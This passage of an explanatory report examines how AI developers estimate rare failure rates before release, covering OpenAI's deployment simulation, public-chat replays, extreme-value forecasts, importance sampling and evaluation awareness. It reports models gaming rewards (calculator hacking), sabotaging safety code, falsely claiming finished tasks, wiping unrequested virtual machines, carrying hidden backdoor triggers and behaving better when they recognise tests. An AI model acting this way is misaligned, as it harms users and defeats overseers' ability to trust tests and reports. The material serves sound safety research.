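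Three behaviours largely decided this result. Simulation gained a great deal on lying about tools, lost about as much on fabricated facts, and also lost on calculator hacking. Without fabricated facts the average would have favoured simulation, but leaving out the worst failures would improve any forecasting record. The team deserves credit for correcting an error that had favoured its own method. It had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of unchanged rates look worse than it was. Before the correction, p was 0.20.

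Simulation predicted better than the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Part of this contrast is inevitable, because using the old rate assumes no change and so works badly when rates change a lot. The contrast also reflects how simulation works, since it adds information when a model differs from its predecessor and adds error when it doesn't. Simulation also predicted better than rates estimated from the difficult prompts for six of nine kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count that as confirmation, because they had corrected a mistake in the prompt-based estimates after seeing the outcome.

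### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, earning reward in training without doing what the trainers wanted. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT conversations with these models.

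When the team replayed old GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, the automated audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI would have found it before release if it had run the audit then. The old conversations only needed to contain the kind of request that triggers the behaviour, because GPT-5.1 produced the behaviour itself in its new responses.

A single detection is modest evidence that the audit works well in general. Suppose a good audit would find 90% of new problems as common as this one, and a poor audit would find 30%. A detection is then three times as likely if the audit is good, which is about 5 decibans of evidence. The evidence is weaker still because the researchers knew there was something to find. They describe it as limited and note that the behaviour was relatively common.

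After GPT-5.4's release, the team audited 700,000 real answers and found no new kind of misalignment. They had calculated in advance that a new behaviour occurring once in 35,000 answers should appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With an allowance for up to ten new behaviours, the audit can rule out any that occurs more than once in 35,000 answers, but only if it detects every behaviour that appears at least ten times. Calculator hacking is the only real case the team offers to support that assumption.

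Calculator hacking also had the largest error among the GPT-5.4 forecasts. The forecast rate was about one answer in 59,000, but the actual rate was one in 2,800, 21 times as high. OpenAI already had a name for this behaviour, a grader for it and months of data on it. A developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem almost solved when it had tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

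### Errors from the simulated environment

Predicted rates might have differed from observed ones because the conversations changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, or because the simulation differed from the real ChatGPT. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues first replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Only the simulated environment could then explain a difference from the observed rates, since the model and conversations were the real ones. They then compared GPT-5.4's answers in those conversations with its answers in GPT-5.2's. Both used the same simulated environment, so any difference had to come from the conversations.

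The environment was the main source of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main problem was the software it used to generate answers, which differed from the software behind the real ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this.

These results mostly support sampling. Old conversations predicted new ones fairly well, at least from one GPT-5 model to the next, and engineers can work on reducing the remaining error. But a random sample of real requests isn't enough if the system is tested in a slightly different environment from the one it runs in after release. The calculations of likelihood ratios from sample size don't account for the error this causes, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

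The environment is harder to copy for agents. A coding agent may use hundreds of tools in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network. Its developer can't restore the whole outside world to an earlier state, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools' responses. That model can use the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to online services.

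The team tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. A judge model was shown the real and simulated endings of each task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the additional sources and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the judge was GPT-5.4, which also simulated the tools. It may overlook differences that would matter to another model or affect the count of a rare behaviour.

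### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method "still experimental" and warns of sometimes significant biases. By July, the company had changed its simulation so much that it could no longer compare the forecasts fairly with the observed rates, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains. The release therefore did not provide the expected second test, which would have used forecasts that nobody had revised afterwards. GPT-5.4 was then still the only release with forecasts that OpenAI had scored without first seeing the outcome. OpenAI says it will make scoring a priority for future models. Any developer that keeps improving its method can run into this problem, and the simplest remedy is to keep a copy of the old software and run it again.

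For GPT-5.6 Sol, the company checked the environment in advance by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Some of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be chance. These figures measure how well the simulation reproduces a model that people are already using. They are not forecast errors, because they leave out any change in the conversations.

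OpenAI also now simulates both the old and new models on the same conversations and compares the results. Previously, it compared simulated rates for the new model with observed rates for the old one. If the simulation doubles some rate for both models, the error cancels out in the new comparison. It does not cancel out if it affects the models differently, which is quite possible for behaviour that depends on a tool they use in different ways.

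The comparison predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content from Sol than from GPT-5.5, at a rate of 0.07%, and about 30% fewer false claims to have finished a task. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for testing many behaviours at once, so up to one in ten unchanged behaviours could still appear on its list of significant changes. It saw no calculator hacking in the simulation. Given the GPT-5.4 forecast, that result would mean little if the environment still suppressed the behaviour, but rather more if the repairs worked.

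The best sign of success since June comes from coding inside OpenAI. The simulation predicted that Sol would more often take seriously misaligned actions, which OpenAI defines as ones that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one real case a user had allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, chose three others without asking and wiped those. When the company monitored its employees' use of Sol, it saw increases "of similar magnitude" to the predicted ones. Some of the replayed tasks, however, came from employees who were already using an almost finished version of Sol. The simulation therefore had a preview of how people would use the new model, which a developer forecasting a public release normally lacks. (OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-6 Astra with more than 54,000 internal tasks.)

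### Public conversations from 2023

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models and compared the results with the real rates. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

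In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the predicted and real rates. The error was less than a factor of 11 for 95% of the predictions. When given WildChat messages, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although people had written those messages more than a year before the model existed. This failure apparently depended more on the model than on anything new in how people used it.

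Old conversations were much worse at predicting the rates of other failures. Sheahan and Carroll marked six behaviours as closely connected with agents, including promises to work in the background and false claims to have completed a task. The prediction errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains hardly any work of this kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% contained only a greeting. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where agents are much less common than in Codex, so WildChat would probably give even worse predictions for a product built around agents.

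Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a tool that Anthropic built to provoke serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This may be because everyday failures predict more dangerous ones, or because everyday failures also make up much of a Petri score. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models. Repeating the comparison with an older OpenAI judge gave almost the same ranking, but this doesn't rule out bias, since both judges come from the same company.

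The ranking is not a forecast of failure rates in the other companies' products. Only those companies have the private conversations needed to check such a forecast. Williams and colleagues urge other laboratories to measure how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour.

### When people start using the model differently

The failure rate after release is an average over everything people do with the model. If a share sᵢ of inputs is of kind i and the model fails on a fraction fᵢ of them, the overall rate is

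s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

Replaying old conversations with a new model updates the failure fraction for each kind of use but keeps the old shares of use. If only the shares change, a tester who can predict the change can correct for it. For example, if coding is expected to rise from 10% to 20% of use, the tester can count each coding conversation double and every other conversation slightly less. This correction doesn't work for a kind of use that was absent from the sample, because there are no conversations to count more heavily.

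Suppose a model handles 30,000 old conversations without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate on that mix is probably below one in 10,000. The company then releases the model with a new tool, which soon accounts for 2% of use, and the model fails on one in 100 of those tasks. These failures alone bring the overall rate to one in 5,000, twice the estimated limit. Testing ten times as many old conversations without a failure would lower that limit to one in 100,000, making the tester more confident in an estimate even further from the actual rate.

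A more capable model by itself changes what people ask for, because they ask for what they believe a model can do. People don't give a week of programming work to a chatbot that loses track after ten minutes, so conversations with it contain no such requests. They start making those requests when a successor can do the work. OpenAI concedes that past conversations may not match how people use a more capable model after a major product change or the release of a new tool. Williams and colleagues add that their good results within the GPT-5 series are not evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do.

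Use changes even without a new model. The team found that weekly rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during one model's time in service than they changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation may reflect OpenAI's own adjustments, such as new standing instructions to the model. The team had sampled from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but now thinks the most recent weeks would have been better. Sampling recent weeks helps with gradual drift, but it can't account for a tool that doesn't exist until release day.

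Replayed conversations also contain the old model's answers. If a new model slowly encourages people to depend on it, their messages will change over the course of a conversation. A replay can't show this change, because the users wrote their messages in response to the old model and the new model gives only one answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. However, GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional dependence in 32.1 per 100,000 answers, about three times the forecast of 10.6. The simulated environment may explain much of that error, so it is only weak evidence that testing single answers misses gradual effects.

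### Safe in conversation, unsafe at work

A change in use matters more because a model that behaves well in conversation can still behave badly as an agent. Anthropic published an example in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early so that its tests appear to have passed. They then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme, choosing ones where cheating was possible.

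The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious people and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect.

They then gave the model ordinary safety training on prompts that resembled chatbot conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in similar tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks. A large random sample of chats could have shown no failures, and the upper limit on the chat failure rate estimated from it could have been correct, while the same model was still sabotaging code. Safety training on a wider range of situations reduced the problem, which suggests that it had persisted because the first training was too narrow.

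The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of cheating and picked tasks that invited it. Something similar could happen in ordinary development. Developers have the most data about how people already use their models, so they are likely to train and test most thoroughly on those uses. A model may then behave better in old kinds of conversation than in new ones, in which case a forecast from old conversations will be too optimistic.

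OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks narrows this gap because it samples agents at work. But the tasks come from OpenAI's own employees, and the company warns that they differ from what customers do. The attack on Hugging Face shows how far a new use can depart from such a sample. It began two days after the date on the GPT-5.6 card, in which OpenAI forecast that serious misbehaviour in coding would remain rare. OpenAI based that forecast on employees' tasks and did not claim that it covered hacking tests.

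For a new kind of use, a developer has to create the first sample by giving the system to a small group and grading what happens before everyone else gets it. The GPT-5.4 measurements began a week after the release and covered two weeks. Conversations sampled after release come from actual use of the model in its real environment, but any failures in them have already reached users.

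## Whether sampling can reach failures rare enough to matter

Even a sample that matches real use perfectly can be too small to contain a serious failure. Suppose a model gives someone dangerous instructions once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a random sample of one million conversations misses this failure is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90.

A clean result from a million test conversations would be only 0.4 decibans of evidence that the model doesn't have this fault. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would still be three per million conversations, which is 3,000 failures a day at a billion conversations a day.

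| Failure rate | Chance that a sample of one million misses it | Sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Failures a day at a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 30 million | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% | 3 billion | 1 |

A large company could run some of these tests. Thirty million conversations is 3% of one day's traffic in this example, although it is 23 times as many as OpenAI analysed in its study of deployment simulation. Grading them would be harder. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000 would raise about 300 false alarms in 30 million conversations, and someone would have to separate those from about three real failures. For a failure that occurs once in a billion conversations, the tester would have to replay and grade three full days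 of traffic before release.

### Software that must almost never fail

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer at that limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to about 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

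*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends the requirement of at most one failure per billion hours. It calculates that if a critical system fails at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, about 30 times the fleet's total flying time.

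Engineers have tried to shorten the wait by extrapolating. A program fails less often as programmers remove bugs, and a curve through the results might show how reliable it will become. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. When they extended a straight line fitted to the logarithms of these rates, it reached the level a flight computer needs after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years on average. Littlewood and Strigini explain that tests tend to find the most frequent bugs first, so each later repair takes longer and improves the program less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

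Butler and Finelli also doubted that such a line would stay straight. Although an experiment can show that a model of failures is wrong at measurable rates, it can't confirm the model at rates too low to measure. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to expect trouble with software in particular. A mechanical part usually fails under too much load, heat or other stress, so an engineer can increase the stress and watch the part approach its limit. Software fails when a specific, often obscure combination of events occurs, and it may show no sign of trouble just short of that combination.

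Some software can be tested fast enough to avoid this limit. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test for the same requirement takes 16 days. AI developers are in a somewhat similar position, because they can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once and don't have to wait for conversations to happen in real time. This lets them test for rarer failures, but it doesn't reduce the number of conversations needed for a given failure rate.

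### Extrapolating from near misses

Unlike most flight software, language models generate text partly at random, so a model might refuse the same request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this randomness to measure how close a model came to failing. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's answer to it shows a given behaviour. A model may refuse two queries in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of one in 100 and the other one in a trillion.

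The riskiest queries matter most, and a larger set of queries will usually contain riskier ones. Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries:

1. They estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test set.
2. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of how rare such a score is. In a test of 1,000 queries, for instance, one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score.
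4. They fit a straight line to these ten points and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share of queries that score above s shrinks exponentially once s is large. If Q is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then

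ln(1/n) = aQ + b,

where a and b are constants, so Q rises in a straight line with ln n. With either of the other two types, the line would bend. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel type partly by analogy with the regular way in which language models improve with more training, and then checked whether it worked.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6), and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and a straight line on the transformed scale means that it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then elicit the failure about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who had seen only refusals could therefore predict these failures.

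To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, they chose one sentence containing harmful information and calculated how likely several Claude models were to produce it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and forecast size, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction.

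The method also worked in smaller trials that were closer to real use. In one, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 complete answers to each query and checked them for useful instructions. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but there was less room for error because probabilities measured from so few answers cover a much narrower range. In another, they gave a model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Those forecasts were also close, but a model's choice between two options may not match what it does when it is free to act.

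All these results rely on the assumption that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues also assume that attackers do not adapt to the model, though they say real attackers may. Distribution shift and adaptive attackers can therefore make the forecast inaccurate, just as they can an ordinary failure rate.

### Making harmful answers more common

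Jones and colleagues mostly forecast the probability of one exact sentence, because it can be calculated with little compute from the model's own word probabilities. A model can reveal the same information in many other sentences, and measuring the total probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed with importance sampling, a statistical technique that makes a rare event common in the sample and then corrects the estimate for that change.

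Testing a model on one answer per request can miss failures that appear when it answers many times. In one experiment, five small open-weight models received 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

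Their method estimates the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed request:

1. Compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find the pattern associated with refusal. Weaken that pattern to create an unsafe version of the model.
2. Adjust the unsafe version so that it stays fairly close to the original, for example by letting the original take over after the first few words. Choose the settings that should make the estimates least noisy.
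3. Sample answers from the unsafe version and have a grader mark the harmful ones.
4. Give each harmful answer a weight, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Add up the weights and divide by the number of answers sampled.

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses and the unsafe version gives the same answers once in ten. A sample of 500 from the unsafe version will contain about 50 harmful answers. If each is 1,000 times less likely under the original, it has a weight of 0.001. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. A direct sample of 500 from the original would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

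Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and can estimate rates around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. On their logarithmic plots, most estimates from 1,000 answers lie close to direct estimates from 10,000. But the direct estimates are poor at low rates. At a true rate of one in 10,000, a direct sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no harmful answer, and the comparison leaves out requests where this happened. The method also produces much lower estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, which are too low to check by direct sampling.

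The weights make the estimate correct on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be far too low. If half the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the unsafe version almost never gives, a typical sample will contain none of that kind, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. The grader can also miss harmful answers, as in any test. Building the unsafe version requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use this method on a closed model.

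A low rate of harmful answers to one wording of a request also may not hold for other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 requests in 25 ways without trying to create a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful answers to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in eight million. For one rewording, the rate was 28%, about two million times as high. A tester who wants to know the risk after release therefore has to sample wordings as well as answers.

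Angell and colleagues used the rates for some of these rewordings to predict the highest rate among the others. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 rewordings to making the forecast and 70% to checking it, so the forecast covered only about twice as many queries as it was based on. Rewordings of the same request could also end up in both groups.

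### Searching for prompts step by step

Some failures depend more on the prompt than on chance in the answer. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, sample prompts that lead to increasingly severe behaviour while keeping track of how rare those prompts are. Their method, RareTrap, needs no access to the model's internals. They tested it on answers that run to extreme length and answers that repeat themselves endlessly, both of which waste computing power. For long answers it works as follows:

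1. Use random numbers to generate 1,000 prompts and measure the length of each answer.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest answers and note the length that separates them from the rest. By construction, about one prompt in ten exceeds it.
3. Make small random changes to the numbers behind these 100 prompts. Accept a change only if the new answer is still above that length, and continue until there are again 1,000 prompts.
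4. Repeat, raising the required length each time, until it reaches the target. Multiply the shares from all the rounds to get the overall probability.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the target was an answer of 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The required length rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118. In the last set of prompts, about a third of the answers reached the target. After 3,700 evaluations, the estimate was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. A direct sample of 3,700 answers would have contained only about one that long.

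Each time failures become ten times rarer, RareTrap needs 900 more evaluations, whereas direct sampling needs ten times as many as before. If everything went well, RareTrap could estimate a rate of one in 10 million from about 6,400 evaluations. Direct sampling would need 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once.

Nobody has shown that RareTrap works for failures rare enough to matter. Eshra and colleagues compared it with direct sampling in four cases, with five runs in each. RareTrap's averages and most of its individual runs fell within the 95% intervals from direct sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered. The rarest event in their main results had an estimated rate of about one in 4,300.

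The rates also apply only to the artificial prompts. RareTrap builds each prompt by using random numbers to pick 40 tokens from a chosen language model's vocabulary, which is not how people write. When Eshra and colleagues changed the model that supplied the vocabulary, the share of prompts that sent GPT-OSS-20B past 20,000 tokens fell from 30.5% to 1.8%. They say the figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. To estimate that, a tester would need a way to make small changes to realistic conversations while preserving the proportions in which they occur.

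### When the curve can be trusted

Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones is sound when both lie on the same curve, which is plausible for refusals. The models that Angell and colleagues tested did not divide requests cleanly into safe and unsafe ones, and small changes in wording changed failure rates by many orders of magnitude. A test of a few thousand such requests will contain many near misses, and the worst request after release will probably be a somewhat worse version of one already in the test.

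Extrapolation can miss a backdoor with an isolated trigger, because no other input comes close to activating it. Suppose one input in 10 million activates a model's backdoor, and the model always misbehaves when this happens. On every other input the chance of misbehaviour is tiny, say 10^(−20) for the riskiest query in 100 and 10^(−19) for the riskiest in 1,000. The straight line then predicts a probability below one in a million billion for the riskiest query in 10 million, when the true probability is 1.

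Importance sampling would correctly show that every query in the test was safe, because none contained the trigger. RareTrap would not work if the behaviour were either present or absent with no degrees in between, because the first 1,000 prompts would all score zero, leaving no top tenth.

A successful check of the curve doesn't rule out a trigger either. If Jones and colleagues had tested this model, their 90,000 queries would have had a 99.1% chance of missing the trigger, in which case the forecast would have looked as good as for a model without one. The forecast's success would therefore provide 0.04 decibans of evidence against the trigger. Butler and Finelli's warning about unmeasurable rates fully applies here.

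The comparison with ciphers holds for failures of this kind. In a good cipher, decrypting a message with a key that has 127 of its 128 bits correct still produces nonsense, so a codebreaker can't tell that he is close. Cryptographers design ciphers this way on purpose. AI developers have no reason to, but isolated failures can also arise by accident, as the OpenSSL bug did. Nobody could tell from the multiplications that came out right which ones would come out wrong.

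A developer can't tell from the curve alone which kind of failure the model has. How far the forecast reaches also matters. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three factors of ten and suggest that reaching billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six factors of ten, twice as far on the logarithmic scale. When they used the method to choose between two automated attackers, the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they reached. A forecast over two factors of ten deserves some trust if the behaviour has plenty of near misses, but a forecast over six is a guess about queries unlike any in the test.

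### Harms that add up and harms that need happen only once

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the harm. Many kinds of failure do a little damage each time, and the damage adds up. If a failure occurs at rate p in N conversations and does harm c each time, the expected total harm is p × N × c. Suppose a wrong answer wastes ten minutes of the user's time. After a clean sample of one million, the upper limit of three failures per million implies a loss of at most 500 hours a day across a billion daily conversations. The developer can therefore know that the total loss is fairly small without ever having seen the failure. For such harms an average rate is enough, and ordinary sampling can estimate it. This only holds if each failure does roughly the same amount of harm, because one extremely harmful failure could outweigh all the others.

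Other harms need happen only once, such as an answer that gives a capable group the missing step for a weapon that could kill thousands. The relevant figure is then the chance of at least one failure,

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN).

A model that fails in this way once in a trillion conversations has about a 31% chance of failing within a year at a billion conversations a day. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take three trillion conversations without this failure, or more than eight years of traffic. Showing that the chance of a failure in a year is below 1% would take about 300 years of traffic. The same arithmetic applies to the aircraft fleet. Demonstrating a smaller chance of failure over a system's lifetime takes more lifetimes of testing.

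Jones and colleagues call the chance of at least one failure the aggregate risk, and calculate it from the elicitation probabilities of all the queries. It can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. With 1,000 test queries, their forecasts of this risk were off by a factor of about 20 on average. An error of that size may be tolerable if the forecast is one in a million, but if the forecast is 2%, the actual risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 40%.

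Developers can also try to reach very low rates by combining safeguards. If a model, a filter and an account-monitoring system each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, and they miss independently, all three will miss the same request about once in a billion. A tester could estimate that combined rate by measuring each safeguard's rate with a few thousand requests and multiplying the three results.

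Butler and Finelli examined the same idea in aviation, where several teams write the same program separately and the computer follows the majority. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still probably show no joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

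AI safeguards can share weaknesses too. If one dangerous request in 10,000 uses a trick that defeats all three, the combined miss rate is about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the rate found by multiplying the separate miss rates. Each separate rate could still be close to one in 1,000, so testing each safeguard alone would not reveal the problem. Testing all three together on 30,000 dangerous requests would reveal it 95% of the time.

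## Whether behaviour under test stands for behaviour outside it

A sample can be large and realistic and still prove little if the model fails only when it thinks nobody is testing it. Researchers call a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test evaluation awareness. To see what it does to the evidence, take an unsafe model that fails on a share p of ordinary inputs but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the test inputs, its chance of getting through n of them without a failure is

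(1 − (1 − r)p)^n ≈ e^(−(1 − r)pn).

With p at one in 10,000 and r at 99%, a sample of 30,000 counts as only 300, because the unsafe model suspects a test in the rest and behaves safely. It then passes the whole sample 97% of the time. A safe model always passes, so the likelihood ratio of a clean sample falls from 20 to about 1.03.

| Share of tests the unsafe model recognises | Inputs that count, out of 30,000 | Likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence |
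|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 20 | 13.0 decibans |
| 50% | 15,000 | 4.5 | 6.5 decibans |
| 90% | 3,000 | 1.35 | 1.3 decibans |
| 99% | 300 | 1.03 | 0.1 decibans |

A larger sample can make up for the lost evidence as long as the model fails to recognise some tests, but if it recognises 99% of them, getting back to 13 decibans takes three million inputs. The calculation also assumes that the model is no better at recognising the inputs on which it would fail than any others. This is doubtful, because an invitation to sabotage a safety experiment looks more like a test than a request for a recipe does. The real loss may therefore be greater.

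### How easily a model can tell

Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 recognises tests by giving a separate copy of the model full records of conversations and asking whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. In each of six groups of conventional tests, the copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records as tests. It gave the same label to 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones, in which GPT-5.2 had written new replies to its users' old messages. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came largely from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

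If an unsafe model recognised tests at these rates and behaved well whenever it did, 30,000 clean inputs from a conventional test would give a likelihood ratio of at most 1.03, while 30,000 from simulated deployment would give about 17, close to the original 20. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the copy knew to look for a test and saw the whole record, whereas a model at work has to become suspicious on its own, with less information.

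Williams and colleagues also used monitors to read GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. One monitor looked for statements that the model was in an alignment test. Another looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the work will be graded or monitored.

| Source of the conversations | Labelled a test when asked | Voiced awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
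|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

A model's silence about being tested is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed the test. GPT-5.2 could identify every one of the reward-hacking tests when asked, but it voiced awareness of an alignment test in only about one in 80.

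### Whether models act on what they notice

A model can recognise a test, and even say so, without behaving differently. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, first reported that GPT-5 deceived less often when it voiced awareness of a test, which suggested that the model behaved well because it was being tested. In 2025, *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* withdrew that conclusion. GPT-5 had voiced awareness of an alignment test in 14.4% of all runs, but in only 7.2% of the runs in which it deceived. Differences between the test scenarios explained this gap. If one scenario is easy to recognise as a test and offers little temptation to deceive, and another is the reverse, awareness and honesty will go together overall even if neither affects the other. Within single scenarios, Apollo found no consistent link. In one of them, GPT-5 deceived more often when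 it voiced awareness, apparently because it thought harder about the ethical conflict in the runs where it went on to deceive.

Apollo still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in tests than elsewhere. A more direct method is to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by dampening the patterns of internal activity that represent being tested. According to the company's results, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperating with harmful instructions and misuse, and had little effect on other tests.

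Anthropic offered two explanations, which the experiment can't tell apart. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest. Or suspicion may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case a real criminal's request would also make it suspicious, and it would refuse. According to thezvi, the dampening also reduced the model's voiced awareness of being tested much more than its unvoiced awareness, so the effect may be modest partly because the model could still tell it was being tested.

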